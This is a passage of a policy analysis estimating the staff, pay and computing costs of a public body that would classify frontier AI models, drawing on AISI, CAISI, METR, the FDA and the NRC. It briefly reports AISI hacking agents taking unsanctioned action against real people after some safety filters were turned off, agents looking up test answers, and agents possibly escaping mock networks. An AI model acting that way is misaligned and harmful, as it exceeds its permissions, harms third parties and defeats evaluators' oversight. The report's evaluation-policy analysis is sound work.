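| 2021 | 4,461 | 148.6 | 30 |
| 2022 | 4,582 | 120.6 | 38 |
| 2023 | 4,807 | 120.6 | 40 |
| 2024 | 5,001 | 117.0 | 43 |
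| 2025 | 5,153 | 119.3 | 43 |

Staff per application rose by 44% in four years, and more than half of the rise came in 2022, when applications fell sharply. The ratio is compatible with several explanations. The FDA may have been short of people in 2021, or it may have had more than it needed in 2025. Applications may also have become harder, or companies may have asked for more advice on drugs they had not yet submitted.

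Some FDA staff also do work that isn't tied to a single application. In 2025 the agency issued 40 guidance documents and held 32 public meetings on human drugs and biologics. The figure of 33 people per application includes staff who write the rules as well as those who apply them. A new AI regulator would have to write many of its own rules, and would need staff for that before it classified any models.

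### Who tests, and how quickly the product changes

The same ratio can also represent very different work. The FDA's staff, 33 per application, review trials that drug companies run, whereas AISI's staff, four per model, do much of the testing themselves. A fair comparison would count company testers as well as government staff for both drugs and AI, which would greatly raise the drug total because of clinical trials.

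Drug and nuclear regulators can spread the cost of a large review over many years of use, because an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale and a reactor can run for decades. Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in under eight months, with three other versions in between, so an evaluator would have had about two months on average with each version before the next. Some of the work carries over from one version to the next, but how much depends on what the developer changed, which an outside evaluator may not know.

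Annual ratios also average out the busiest weeks. At four people per release, each model gets four working years if releases are evenly spaced. But on 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on the same day. If AISI had put all 100 of its technical staff on those three for a 30-day review, each model would have received fewer than three working years, and every other project would have stopped for a month. The NRC can plan for a reactor review years ahead, but AI developers seldom give outsiders that much notice.

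Public budgets change much more slowly than AI companies release models. IFP pointed out that the administration prepared its $27 million request for the American center before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 by the time the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October.

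## Pay and the competition for technical staff

Britain's AISI offers salaries of up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost the same as the $197,200 maximum at its American counterpart, CAISI. AI developers pay similar specialists up to about four times as much, not counting shares. That makes recruitment harder for both government evaluators, but it cannot explain why AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff while CAISI remains much smaller and has no openings.

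### What the evaluators pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reaches its top salary by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives the amounts.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
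| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of total pay but does not count towards the pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, which at level 7 is about £21,600 a year. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an offensive security researcher at £45,505 to £51,465. AISI's base salary at level 4 is in the same range, but the allowance nearly doubles it.

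AISI's managers can earn less than some of its researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, offered £100,000 to £162,500, so a director at the bottom of the range would earn less than a level 5 specialist. The deputy director for recruitment and operations gets £81,000 to £117,800, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for its Head of Preparedness, who runs its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*. Before shares, that is 2.5 to 4.1 times the AISI director's salary.

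(The two AISI adverts also put its whole staff at 200 to 250, about twice the total that IFP's ratio of technical to support staff implied. On that count AISI has 40 to 50 people per developer.)

The American limit comes from the General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional federal staff. By law, pay on this scale cannot exceed the salary of a certain rank of political appointee, which was $195,200 in 2025 and is $197,200 in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* shows that staff in the top grade in Washington reach the cap at the sixth of ten steps. Without the cap, the tenth step would pay about $220,000. CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, has its own pay system, but its February 2026 advert for CAISSI's technical staff, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, also offered at most $197,200. My Federal Retirement describes a proposed pay freeze that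 may keep the scale from rising in 2027.

### What developers and METR pay

In February 2026, NIST advertised for a *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* to test how attackers could use AI models, at a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* offers $320,000 to $850,000 for nearly the same job, so its lowest salary is 1.6 times NIST's highest.

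Most other employers fall in between. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* lists a base salary of $380,000 to $500,000, while Google DeepMind offers a frontier safety scientist $174,000 to $253,000. METR, the Berkeley nonprofit, pays the people who run its evaluations $286,000 to $503,000, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The table compares the bottom and top of each range with those of the NIST cyber post.

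| Employer and work | Salary | Multiple of NIST's bottom and top | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | $87,000–$195,000 | 0.7 and 1.0 | Pension |
| Google DeepMind, frontier safety | $174,000–$253,000 | 1.4 and 1.3 | 15% bonus target, shares |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | 2.2 and 1.9 | 25% bonus target, shares |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–$445,000 | 2.4 and 2.3 | Shares |
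| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks | $380,000–$500,000 | 3.1 and 2.5 | Bonus, shares |
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | 2.3 and 2.6 | Pension matching |
| Anthropic, cyber red team | $320,000–$850,000 | 2.6 and 4.3 | Shares |

Google DeepMind's lower range overlaps with NIST's, so at that level most of the difference in pay comes from the bonus and shares. These are also American salaries, mostly for jobs in or near San Francisco. Developers generally pay less in London, so a specialist who wants to stay there gives up less pay by joining AISI than the table suggests.

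As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer and competes on salary. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" and lists a retirement savings match of up to 8% of salary. METR (2026) advertised a salary of $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to manage the computer systems on which it runs Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. The AISI staff who built Inspect can earn at most about $195,000.

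METR's pay is in some ways harder for governments to compete with than Anthropic's. Someone who prefers public-interest work to a developer's shares can do much the same work at METR for more than twice CAISSI's salary. A government evaluator has to offer something other than pay, such as access to classified information or direct influence on policy.

### Shares and total packages

The developers' adverts do not state the value of the shares, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is large. Kabir's figure of $107,000 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $1.28 million a year, or 6.5 times the American pay cap. Since that average is well above the highest salary in the red team advert, shares probably account for much of it. The average covers every kind of employee, and the accounting cost of shares tends to rise with a company's value, so a new recruit's offer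 could be very different.

Many AISI staff gave up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies, according to The Star. How these packages compare with AISI's pay depends on how many years they cover. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times AISI's top salary. If the $2 million were spread over four years, a common period for share awards, it would be $500,000 a year, or 2.6 times the top salary.

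### Ways round the American pay cap

CAISI can pay above the General Schedule cap, though usually not by much. IFP recommended senior scientific and professional posts for CAISI's leading researchers. The pay ceiling for these posts can be as high as the one for senior executives, which is $228,000 (Federal Register, 2026). That is 16% above the General Schedule cap but $92,000 below the lowest salary in Anthropic's red team advert. IFP also suggested using the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring process.

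Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend them employees, who can keep their usual salaries. For-profit companies cannot take part, so AI developers could not lend staff to CAISI this way. IFP called these loans, and those from other federal agencies, piecemeal solutions that would not be enough even for its cheaper, $26 million version of the center.

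CAISI has also tried less formal arrangements. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits, and one CAISI team takes research associates through the National Academies. A bill called the EPIC Act would let charities and industry pay for fellowships through a new NIST Foundation. But a fellow whose salary came from a developer would have a conflict of interest in evaluating that developer's models.

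The FDA has much more freedom in hiring and pay. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets it hire scientific, technical and professional staff for its work on medical products outside the normal process, and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. Few probably earn close to that, since pay and benefits in drug review average about $236,000 per FTE. At the NRC, where most staff come under the ordinary federal cap, the average for direct staff is $228,000 ($361.3 million ÷ 1,582.1 FTEs). If benefits add about a third to salaries, the average salary is between $170,000 and $180,000 at both agencies.

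The NRC had not needed its main new hiring powers under the ADVANCE Act, so neither regulator's experience shows that an agency needs very high salaries across the board. Ordinary federal pay may still be too low for AI staff, because nuclear engineers and drug reviewers seldom have outside offers like Anthropic's.

If Congress gave CAISI the FDA's $400,000 pay limit, its salaries could reach the lower part of the ranges at OpenAI, METR and Anthropic. Paying 20 senior reviewers $400,000 each instead of $197,200 would cost an extra $4.1 million a year, which is less than 5% of AISI's budget but about two-fifths of CAISI's. CAISI would therefore need a larger appropriation before a higher pay limit would help much.

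### Whether pay is the main limit

CAISSI had posts to fill in February 2026, but by 30 September NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of its teams as not hiring. This suggests that low pay was not the center's main problem, since low pay would have left it with vacancies it could not fill. A lack of money is a likely reason, because the period covered by the center's technology loan ended on the same day. The center also had no permanent director.

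Some evidence points to a shortage of candidates. NIST advertised a technical post on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team under direct-hire authority, which it uses for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans, but the agency generally has to declare a shortage or a critical need first, so NIST's wording is partly a legal formality.

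AISI is better evidence that an evaluator can recruit on this sort of salary. It hired more than 100 technical staff in under three years, with a top salary almost equal to CAISI's. But it had far more money than CAISI, and its competitors in London probably paid less than those in San Francisco. It also offers researchers access to models before release and direct access to the prime minister's office. Some staff described their time there to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

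The pay limit probably affects experienced people more than those early in their careers. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* advertises a level 6 post at £125,000 to £135,000, so promotion to level 7 would add only £10,000 to £20,000. A developer can give a successful team leader a much larger pay rise and more shares. The limit matters for external classification because judging a developer's safety case takes more experience than running a standard test. AISI may therefore struggle to hire enough senior reviewers, even though it has succeeded in hiring testers.

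Weak job security also limits recruitment, especially in the United States. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, most of them recently hired or promoted, and it froze most federal hiring from January to October. According to the Frontier Assessment advert, a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Few people would welcome that condition after leaving a secure job in industry, even at a higher salary.

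The effect of working conditions is clearer at the older regulators. Resignations from the NRC roughly quadrupled in 2025, although the federal pay scale did not fall. Competition from private companies may explain some of them, but the upheaval in government probably contributed. The FDA had the money and the power to pay more, yet it filled fewer than a third of the new posts it had planned for that year.

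Neither AI evaluator appears to publish how many people apply for its jobs or how long its staff stay. Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reports that staff turnover across the British civil service has fallen to a five-year low. That is weak evidence about AISI, whose specialists have much better offers elsewhere than most officials. AISI expects its director to stay at least three years, though this is not binding. NIST can extend an appointment to the Frontier Assessment team to four years without a new competition.

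### Nationality, vetting and speed

CAISI employs only US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers working in the United States. Anthropic sponsors visas for the same kind of specialist, and METR can usually obtain them without going through the annual lottery. CAISI also requires drug tests and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco.

AISI may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality, but its August advert required security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. That rule would exclude most people moving directly from a developer in San Francisco, unless AISI made an exception. Applicants for deputy director had to have clearance already, which ruled out most people in the technology industry, although the job included attracting staff from that industry.

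AI specialists also expect employers to move fast. Hiring in their field normally takes a week from application to onboarding, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and usually requires fair and open competition. In 2024, AISI asked for a faster way to recruit, and the Commission began to allow exceptions through "class approvals".

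The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) explains that a class approval lets a department fill several posts on agreed conditions without asking the Commission about each person. AISI still had to interview candidates on their technical skills and behaviour, and to report how it used the exceptions. It began with a small number of recruits. The Commission then raised the allowance for AISI's parent department and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

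AISI is still unlikely to hire many people within a week. Candidates for its August post faced a screening interview, a work test, three more interviews and then security vetting. Some of this delay is justified because AISI handles unreleased models and information about weapons.

### Moving between developers and evaluators

Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute's website. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

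Former employees of AI developers know how those companies build models and where the companies' own tests are likely to be weak. This knowledge is especially useful to AISI because developers may tell it little about how they train their models. But it goes out of date quickly, and former employees may have signed agreements that prevent them from using the details.

Recruits from developers may also own shares in them. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $10,000 then would have grown to about $2.25 million, less any dilution from later share issues.

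In the United States, a member of CAISI's Frontier Assessment team must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Federal criminal law bars employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. An exemption for small holdings covers publicly traded shares but not shares in unlisted companies.

These rules would matter more if an evaluator assigned safety levels. An official who owned Anthropic shares could not credibly grade Anthropic's models. Grading OpenAI's models would also be a problem, because a strict level for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The evaluator would oversee only a handful of developers, so it would have little other work for that person and would probably have to require staff to sell such shares. Shares in an unlisted company can be difficult to sell, so Anthropic's plan to go public could make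 it easier for its employees to move into government.

Hoping to work for a developer can also create a conflict of interest, because it gives an evaluator a reason to treat that developer gently. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict a civil servant's move to a company. On 13 October 2025, the Civil Service Commission took over giving independent advice on how departments apply these rules to civil servants.

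A long mandatory wait before staff could return to a developer would protect the evaluator's independence but discourage people from joining for a short time. Someone who leaves a $400,000 salary for two years at AISI's top pay gives up about $410,000. A year's unpaid wait before returning would raise the loss to about $810,000.

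## The computing power an evaluation needs

One attempt at a long hacking task can cost about $40 at December 2026 list prices, and a thorough round of such tests on one model can cost about $360,000. CAISSI's entire $10 million budget would pay for fewer than 30 rounds, leaving nothing for staff.

### Why agents cost more to test than chatbots

In a simple chatbot test, the model answers each question on a list once. Running a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of 1,000 tokens each, costs about $44 at the prices of the leading models. An agent instead gets a goal, such as breaking into a mock network, and works towards it by issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, sometimes for hours.

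At every step the model has to read the whole transcript again. If each step adds 10,000 tokens, the transcript is 1 million tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 50 million in total (10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 and so on, up to 1 million). This rereading makes up most of an agent's token count. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that in one full run of a mixed set of tests, the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, about 1% as many.

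Testers also need to repeat each task, because an agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and the tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Showing that a model cannot do something therefore takes more repeats than measuring its average score.

Results and costs also depend on the setup around the model, meaning its prompts, its tools and the program that controls it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks that involved using websites. GPT-5 cost $171 in one setup and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The setup explains only part of the cost gap, because the models differ too. Still, a tester who tries just one setup may miss the one where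 a model does best.

A developer might supply an early version of the model, the finished version, and one without safeguards so that testers can measure its underlying capabilities. Results for one version may not hold for the others.

### The cost formula

These factors multiply:

Cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × setups × versions

The price per token is an average, because developers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the list prices for Anthropic's newest models as $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million of output. Storing new input for reuse ("caching" it) raises its price to $10, but Anthropic then charges only $0.20 per million each time the model rereads it. If the model writes half of the text in the 100-step example, one attempt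 costs roughly this:

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier transcript, reread from the cache | 48.5 million | $0.20 | $9.70 |
| New input, with storage | 1 million | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| The model's output | 0.5 million | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | 50 million | $0.79 on average | $39.70 |

Without the cache, the same attempt would cost more than $400.

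With 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, three setups and three versions, the tester makes 9,000 attempts. These use 450 billion tokens and, at $40 per attempt, cost $360,000. That covers only tests of hacking skill, and tests for biological weapons or sabotage would cost extra.

The total depends heavily on pricing details and how the test is run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same headline prices as Claude Fable 5.2, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists rereading at $0.40 per million tokens, with higher rates for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. The 100-step attempt would cost about $80 on Astra, unless the tester shortened the transcript during the run. OpenAI also halves its prices for work submitted in batches. This discount suits lists of questions better than agents, which need each answer before taking the next step.

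A model with a lower list price can also cost more per task. On a coding test that Franzen describes, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which has half the list price for new input and output, cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for nearly the same score.

AI is getting cheaper fast, but evaluators of frontier models benefit less than most customers because they always need the newest model, which is usually the most expensive. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models in September 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a little over half as much per token, but testers now let agents use far more tokens.

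### What published evaluations have cost

Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000. That is about $1.84 per attempt, less than a twentieth of the cost in the worked example. Their agents used an average of about 115,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 50 million in the example.

Even within this project, the average cost of one run ranged from $13 for the cheapest set of tasks, on scientific data analysis, to over $450 for the most expensive, on using websites. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the website tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. A public body that assigned safety levels could hardly skip the most capable model because of the cost.

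The researchers paid for one set of customer-service tests, then found that a standard setup contained some of the test examples and had to discard that setup's results. The $40,000 does not include the researchers' time. Before they built common software for adding sets of tasks, adding one could take a person a week, and building that software was a large engineering project.

Later estimates are similar in size. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these sets at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of the most expensive model on a single software benchmark cost more than $2,200. Universities can afford these sums, but such tests usually measure ordinary usefulness, and they stop long before reaching the limit of the model's abilities.

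### AISI's warning about cheap tests

In July 2026, AISI warned in its briefing *More compute, more capability* that tests with small token budgets can seriously underestimate a model's capabilities. MLex summarised the briefing on 3 July in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

Most evaluators stop an agent when it reaches a fixed limit and record a failure if it has not finished. AISI's researchers instead raised the limit in stages and recorded how results changed. They tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks from cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, according to The Decoder.

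| Tests | Token limit per task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Raised from 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Raised from 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Narrow hacking tasks | 10 million or more | Agents solved about 8% of tasks only at these limits |
| Length of hacking task that the best models can do | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million | Rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
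| Healthcare questions | Above the usual limit | No improvement |

The hours in the fourth row are the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. A model that looks able to do a morning's work under the small limit can therefore do almost two days' work under the large one. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so a small limit also hides some of the progress between generations. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated, with the limit at 2.5 million tokens, that the task length was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the limit at 50 million. Correcting the February estimate similarly would cut the doubling time to about three months.

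A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's mock networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. At the average price in the worked example, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost about $800.

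Each further gain also takes more computing power than the last. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reported that success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled. To illustrate, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require raising the limit from 50 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

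AISI's own attempts were cheaper than the worked example. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many presumably ended early, and the models dated from 2025, whereas the example uses a new model that reaches its token limit. At $10 each, the 9,000 attempts would cost $90,000.

More spending does not always reveal more skill. AISI found no benefit on healthcare questions, where the agent cannot check its own answers, and cited METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking models to reason harder gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on the coding test at its maximum effort setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below. These last two findings do not contradict AISI's main result, because they concern how much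 a model thinks at each step rather than how long it may keep working.

A public body that assigned safety levels would have to choose a token limit as part of the decision, since the same model could fall below a danger threshold under one limit and above it under another. The limit should probably depend on what an attacker could afford. If an attack costs $40 per attempt and works 30% of the time, each success costs about $133, which almost any criminal could afford. AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets", the token limits beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones.

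### Computing power per employee

IFP budgeted much less for computing than OpenAI's researchers use. Its $84 million budget for the American center includes about $5.7 million for computing power, which is 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. IFP puts the all-in cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 and adds 10% for other overhead, so the computing budget is about $31,000 per person per year, or $123 a day over 250 working days.

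OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 days, that comes to $600,000 per person, nearly 20 times IFP's allowance and 1.7 times the all-in cost of one employee at an evaluator. If each of AISI's 100 technical staff used that much, it would cost $60 million, or two-thirds of AISI's budget.

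OpenAI's figure is an imperfect guide to what an evaluator needs. Its researchers use agents all day to write code and run experiments, so use grows with the number of researchers. The cost of testing depends mainly on the number of models and tasks, and one person can start 9,000 attempts. OpenAI also runs its own models, so $2,400 of use costs it less than it would cost a government. The figure will also date quickly. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use had recently been growing at that rate.

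Still, evaluators could use agents for much of the same work, such as writing tests and building mock networks. They also need AI to read the results, since nobody can read 9,000 long transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts for cheating and errors, and found that some agents had looked up the answers online. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. An evaluator that cannot hire enough specialists might use agents to make up for some of the shortage, but it would then rely on the models it is supposed to judge.

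IFP's 8% is therefore probably too low for a body that assigned safety levels. That share, $5.7 million, would pay for about 16 rounds of tests at $360,000 each, but the five main developers release about 25 models a year. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, it would pay for 63 rounds, enough to test every release for two kinds of danger but not for every kind.

### What public supercomputers can run

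The British government gave AISI priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers, which include Isambard-AI in Bristol. These machines can run open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips with roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory each, so ten or more chips could hold one copy of the model, and the whole machine could run several hundred copies.

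AISI can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and test it without the developer seeing the questions. It cannot easily do these things with a closed model. The supercomputers are also useful for research on safeguards and alignment.

A government's own computers do not give its evaluators access to the closed models that matter most for safety levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and run them on computers that they own or rent, so evaluators have to send their questions to those computers. A government could run such a model itself only if the developer handed over the weights and the software needed to use them efficiently. The government would then have to protect them from theft as well as the developer does.

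Open-weight models are also somewhat behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be the best open-weight model at hacking when it ran its tests. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Supercomputer tests of open-weight models can therefore show which abilities are about to become available to everyone, but only some months after closed models gain them.

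An evaluator that tests a closed model through the developer's service needs a way to prove which model answered. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind a service without notice. A body that assigned safety levels would need the developer to keep the tested version fixed, and would need a way to check that customers got the same one.

### Who pays the developer

If an evaluator pays list prices for closed models, part of its public budget goes to the companies it tests. Free credits, which are common, avoid this. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to test its models, and developers also give credits to METR and Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, especially when it has idle computers.

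But a developer that provides the credits can also limit how many tokens a tester uses, and AISI's results show that this would change the findings. A tester with only enough credits for 2.5 million tokens per attempt might report that the best models can do two-hour hacking tasks when they can do 14-hour ones. This could happen even if the developer did not interfere with the test or intend to weaken it. An evaluator that depends on credits also has a reason to avoid annoying the company that renews them.

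A legislature could instead require developers to supply whatever computing power the evaluator considers necessary, free of charge, as a condition of selling the model. Or the evaluator could buy the tokens and bill the developer, as the NRC bills reactor companies for reviews. A large developer could easily afford this, since Anthropic takes in $360,000 about every three minutes. Either way, the evaluator should choose the token limit. Because tests also take up computers that could be serving customers, developers would reasonably want some protection against waste, perhaps a published maximum for each kind of test.

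### Isolated test environments

Besides the cost of tokens, evaluators have to cover the cost of a safe place to test agents that try to break into computers. In July 2026 AISI was running hacking tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

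An isolated environment is a mock network with no route to the internet, except for a guarded connection to the developer's computers when the model is closed. Renting the machines is fairly cheap. A mock network of 20 small virtual machines, at an assumed 10 cents per hour each, would cost $20 for a ten-hour attempt, half the cost of the tokens in the worked example. Running 9,000 such attempts would add $180,000. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for their tests from weeks to hours.

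The larger cost is probably the engineers who build the networks, make them realistic, reset them after each attempt and watch for agents that escape. Isolation removes tools a real attacker would have, such as search engines, public code and up-to-date lists of software flaws. Engineers can copy some of these into the mock network, but they must keep the copies current, and a poor copy may make the model look less dangerous than it is. But isolation also stops agents from looking up the answers to published tests, so it can make the results more accurate as well as making the tests safer to run.

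## How large a body that assigned safety levels would have to be

On fairly modest assumptions, a body that assigned safety levels to eight developers' models would need about 160 people, at a cost of $57 million a year. Computing power would add roughly $12 million to $46 million. Other realistic assumptions raise the staff to several hundred, but hardly any bring it near the size of the NRC, let alone the FDA's drug review programme.

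### A first estimate

The staff needed depends on how many models the body classifies and how long each one takes, plus everyone whose work isn't tied to a particular model:

Staff = (classifications × hours each ÷ productive hours per person + resident inspectors + method developers) × (1 + support posts per specialist)

Method developers would build the tests and write the criteria for each safety level. Resident inspectors would work permanently at AI companies' offices, as the NRC's do at nuclear plants.

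Suppose eight AI developers each release four models a year and each classification takes 3,000 hours. The 32 classifications would take 96,000 hours a year, or 64 full-time staff at 1,500 productive hours each. Two residents per AI developer would add 16 people, and the staff who develop methods another 60, for a total of 140 specialists. One support post for every six specialists would bring the total to 163. At IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 per person, the staff would cost $57 million a year.

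The eight companies could be the five developers that the US government tests or wants to test, plus Meta, Nvidia and one foreign company. The NRC assigns at least two resident inspectors to a plant. The figures of 3,000 hours and 60 method developers are guesses.

Even if the guesses are right, 64 people on casework would be enough only if releases came at regular intervals. One person works about 125 productive hours a month, so finishing a 3,000-hour case in 30 days takes 24 people. The three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September would have needed 72 people. The body would have to keep reserve staff, move its method developers to casework or miss some deadlines.

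### How long one classification takes

METR's outside study of Anthropic in the autumn took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is half a person-year, or about 800 productive hours, on one kind of risk. A classification that covered weapons, hacking, misalignment and automated research would take about 3,200 hours if each took as long.

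The other, larger assessment is by Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is two person-years, or 3,000 hours, on misalignment alone. Assessing four kinds of risk at that rate would take 12,000 hours. The FDA works an average of 7,849 hours on each new drug ingredient, which is between the two estimates, though it doesn't run the trials itself.

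The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | First estimate | Replacement | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 163 | $57 million |
| Productive hours per person | 1,500 | 1,481 (NRC) | 164 | $58 million |
| Developers and releases | 8 and 32 | 5 and 25 (estimate for 2026) | 140 | $49 million |
| Releases per developer | 4 | 9 (Anthropic in 2026) | 257 | $90 million |
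| Hours per classification | 3,000 | 3,200 (METR's pace) | 168 | $59 million |
| Hours per classification | 3,000 | 7,849 (FDA) | 284 | $99 million |
| Hours per classification | 3,000 | 12,000 (Apollo's pace) | 387 | $136 million |
| Residents per developer | 2 | 6 (METR at Anthropic) | 201 | $70 million |
| Method developers | 60 | 70 (from IFP's budget) | 175 | $61 million |
| Support posts per specialist | 1 to 6 | 1 to 1 (AISI) | 280 | $98 million |

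The hours per case make the most difference, followed by support staff and the number of releases.

IFP's ratio of one support employee for every six to ten technical staff is probably too low, even at the top of that range. AISI's job adverts imply that it has at least as many other staff as technical staff. Some of them work on policy and strategy, which a classifying body might not need, but it would need lawyers for appeals and security staff to protect developers' secrets.

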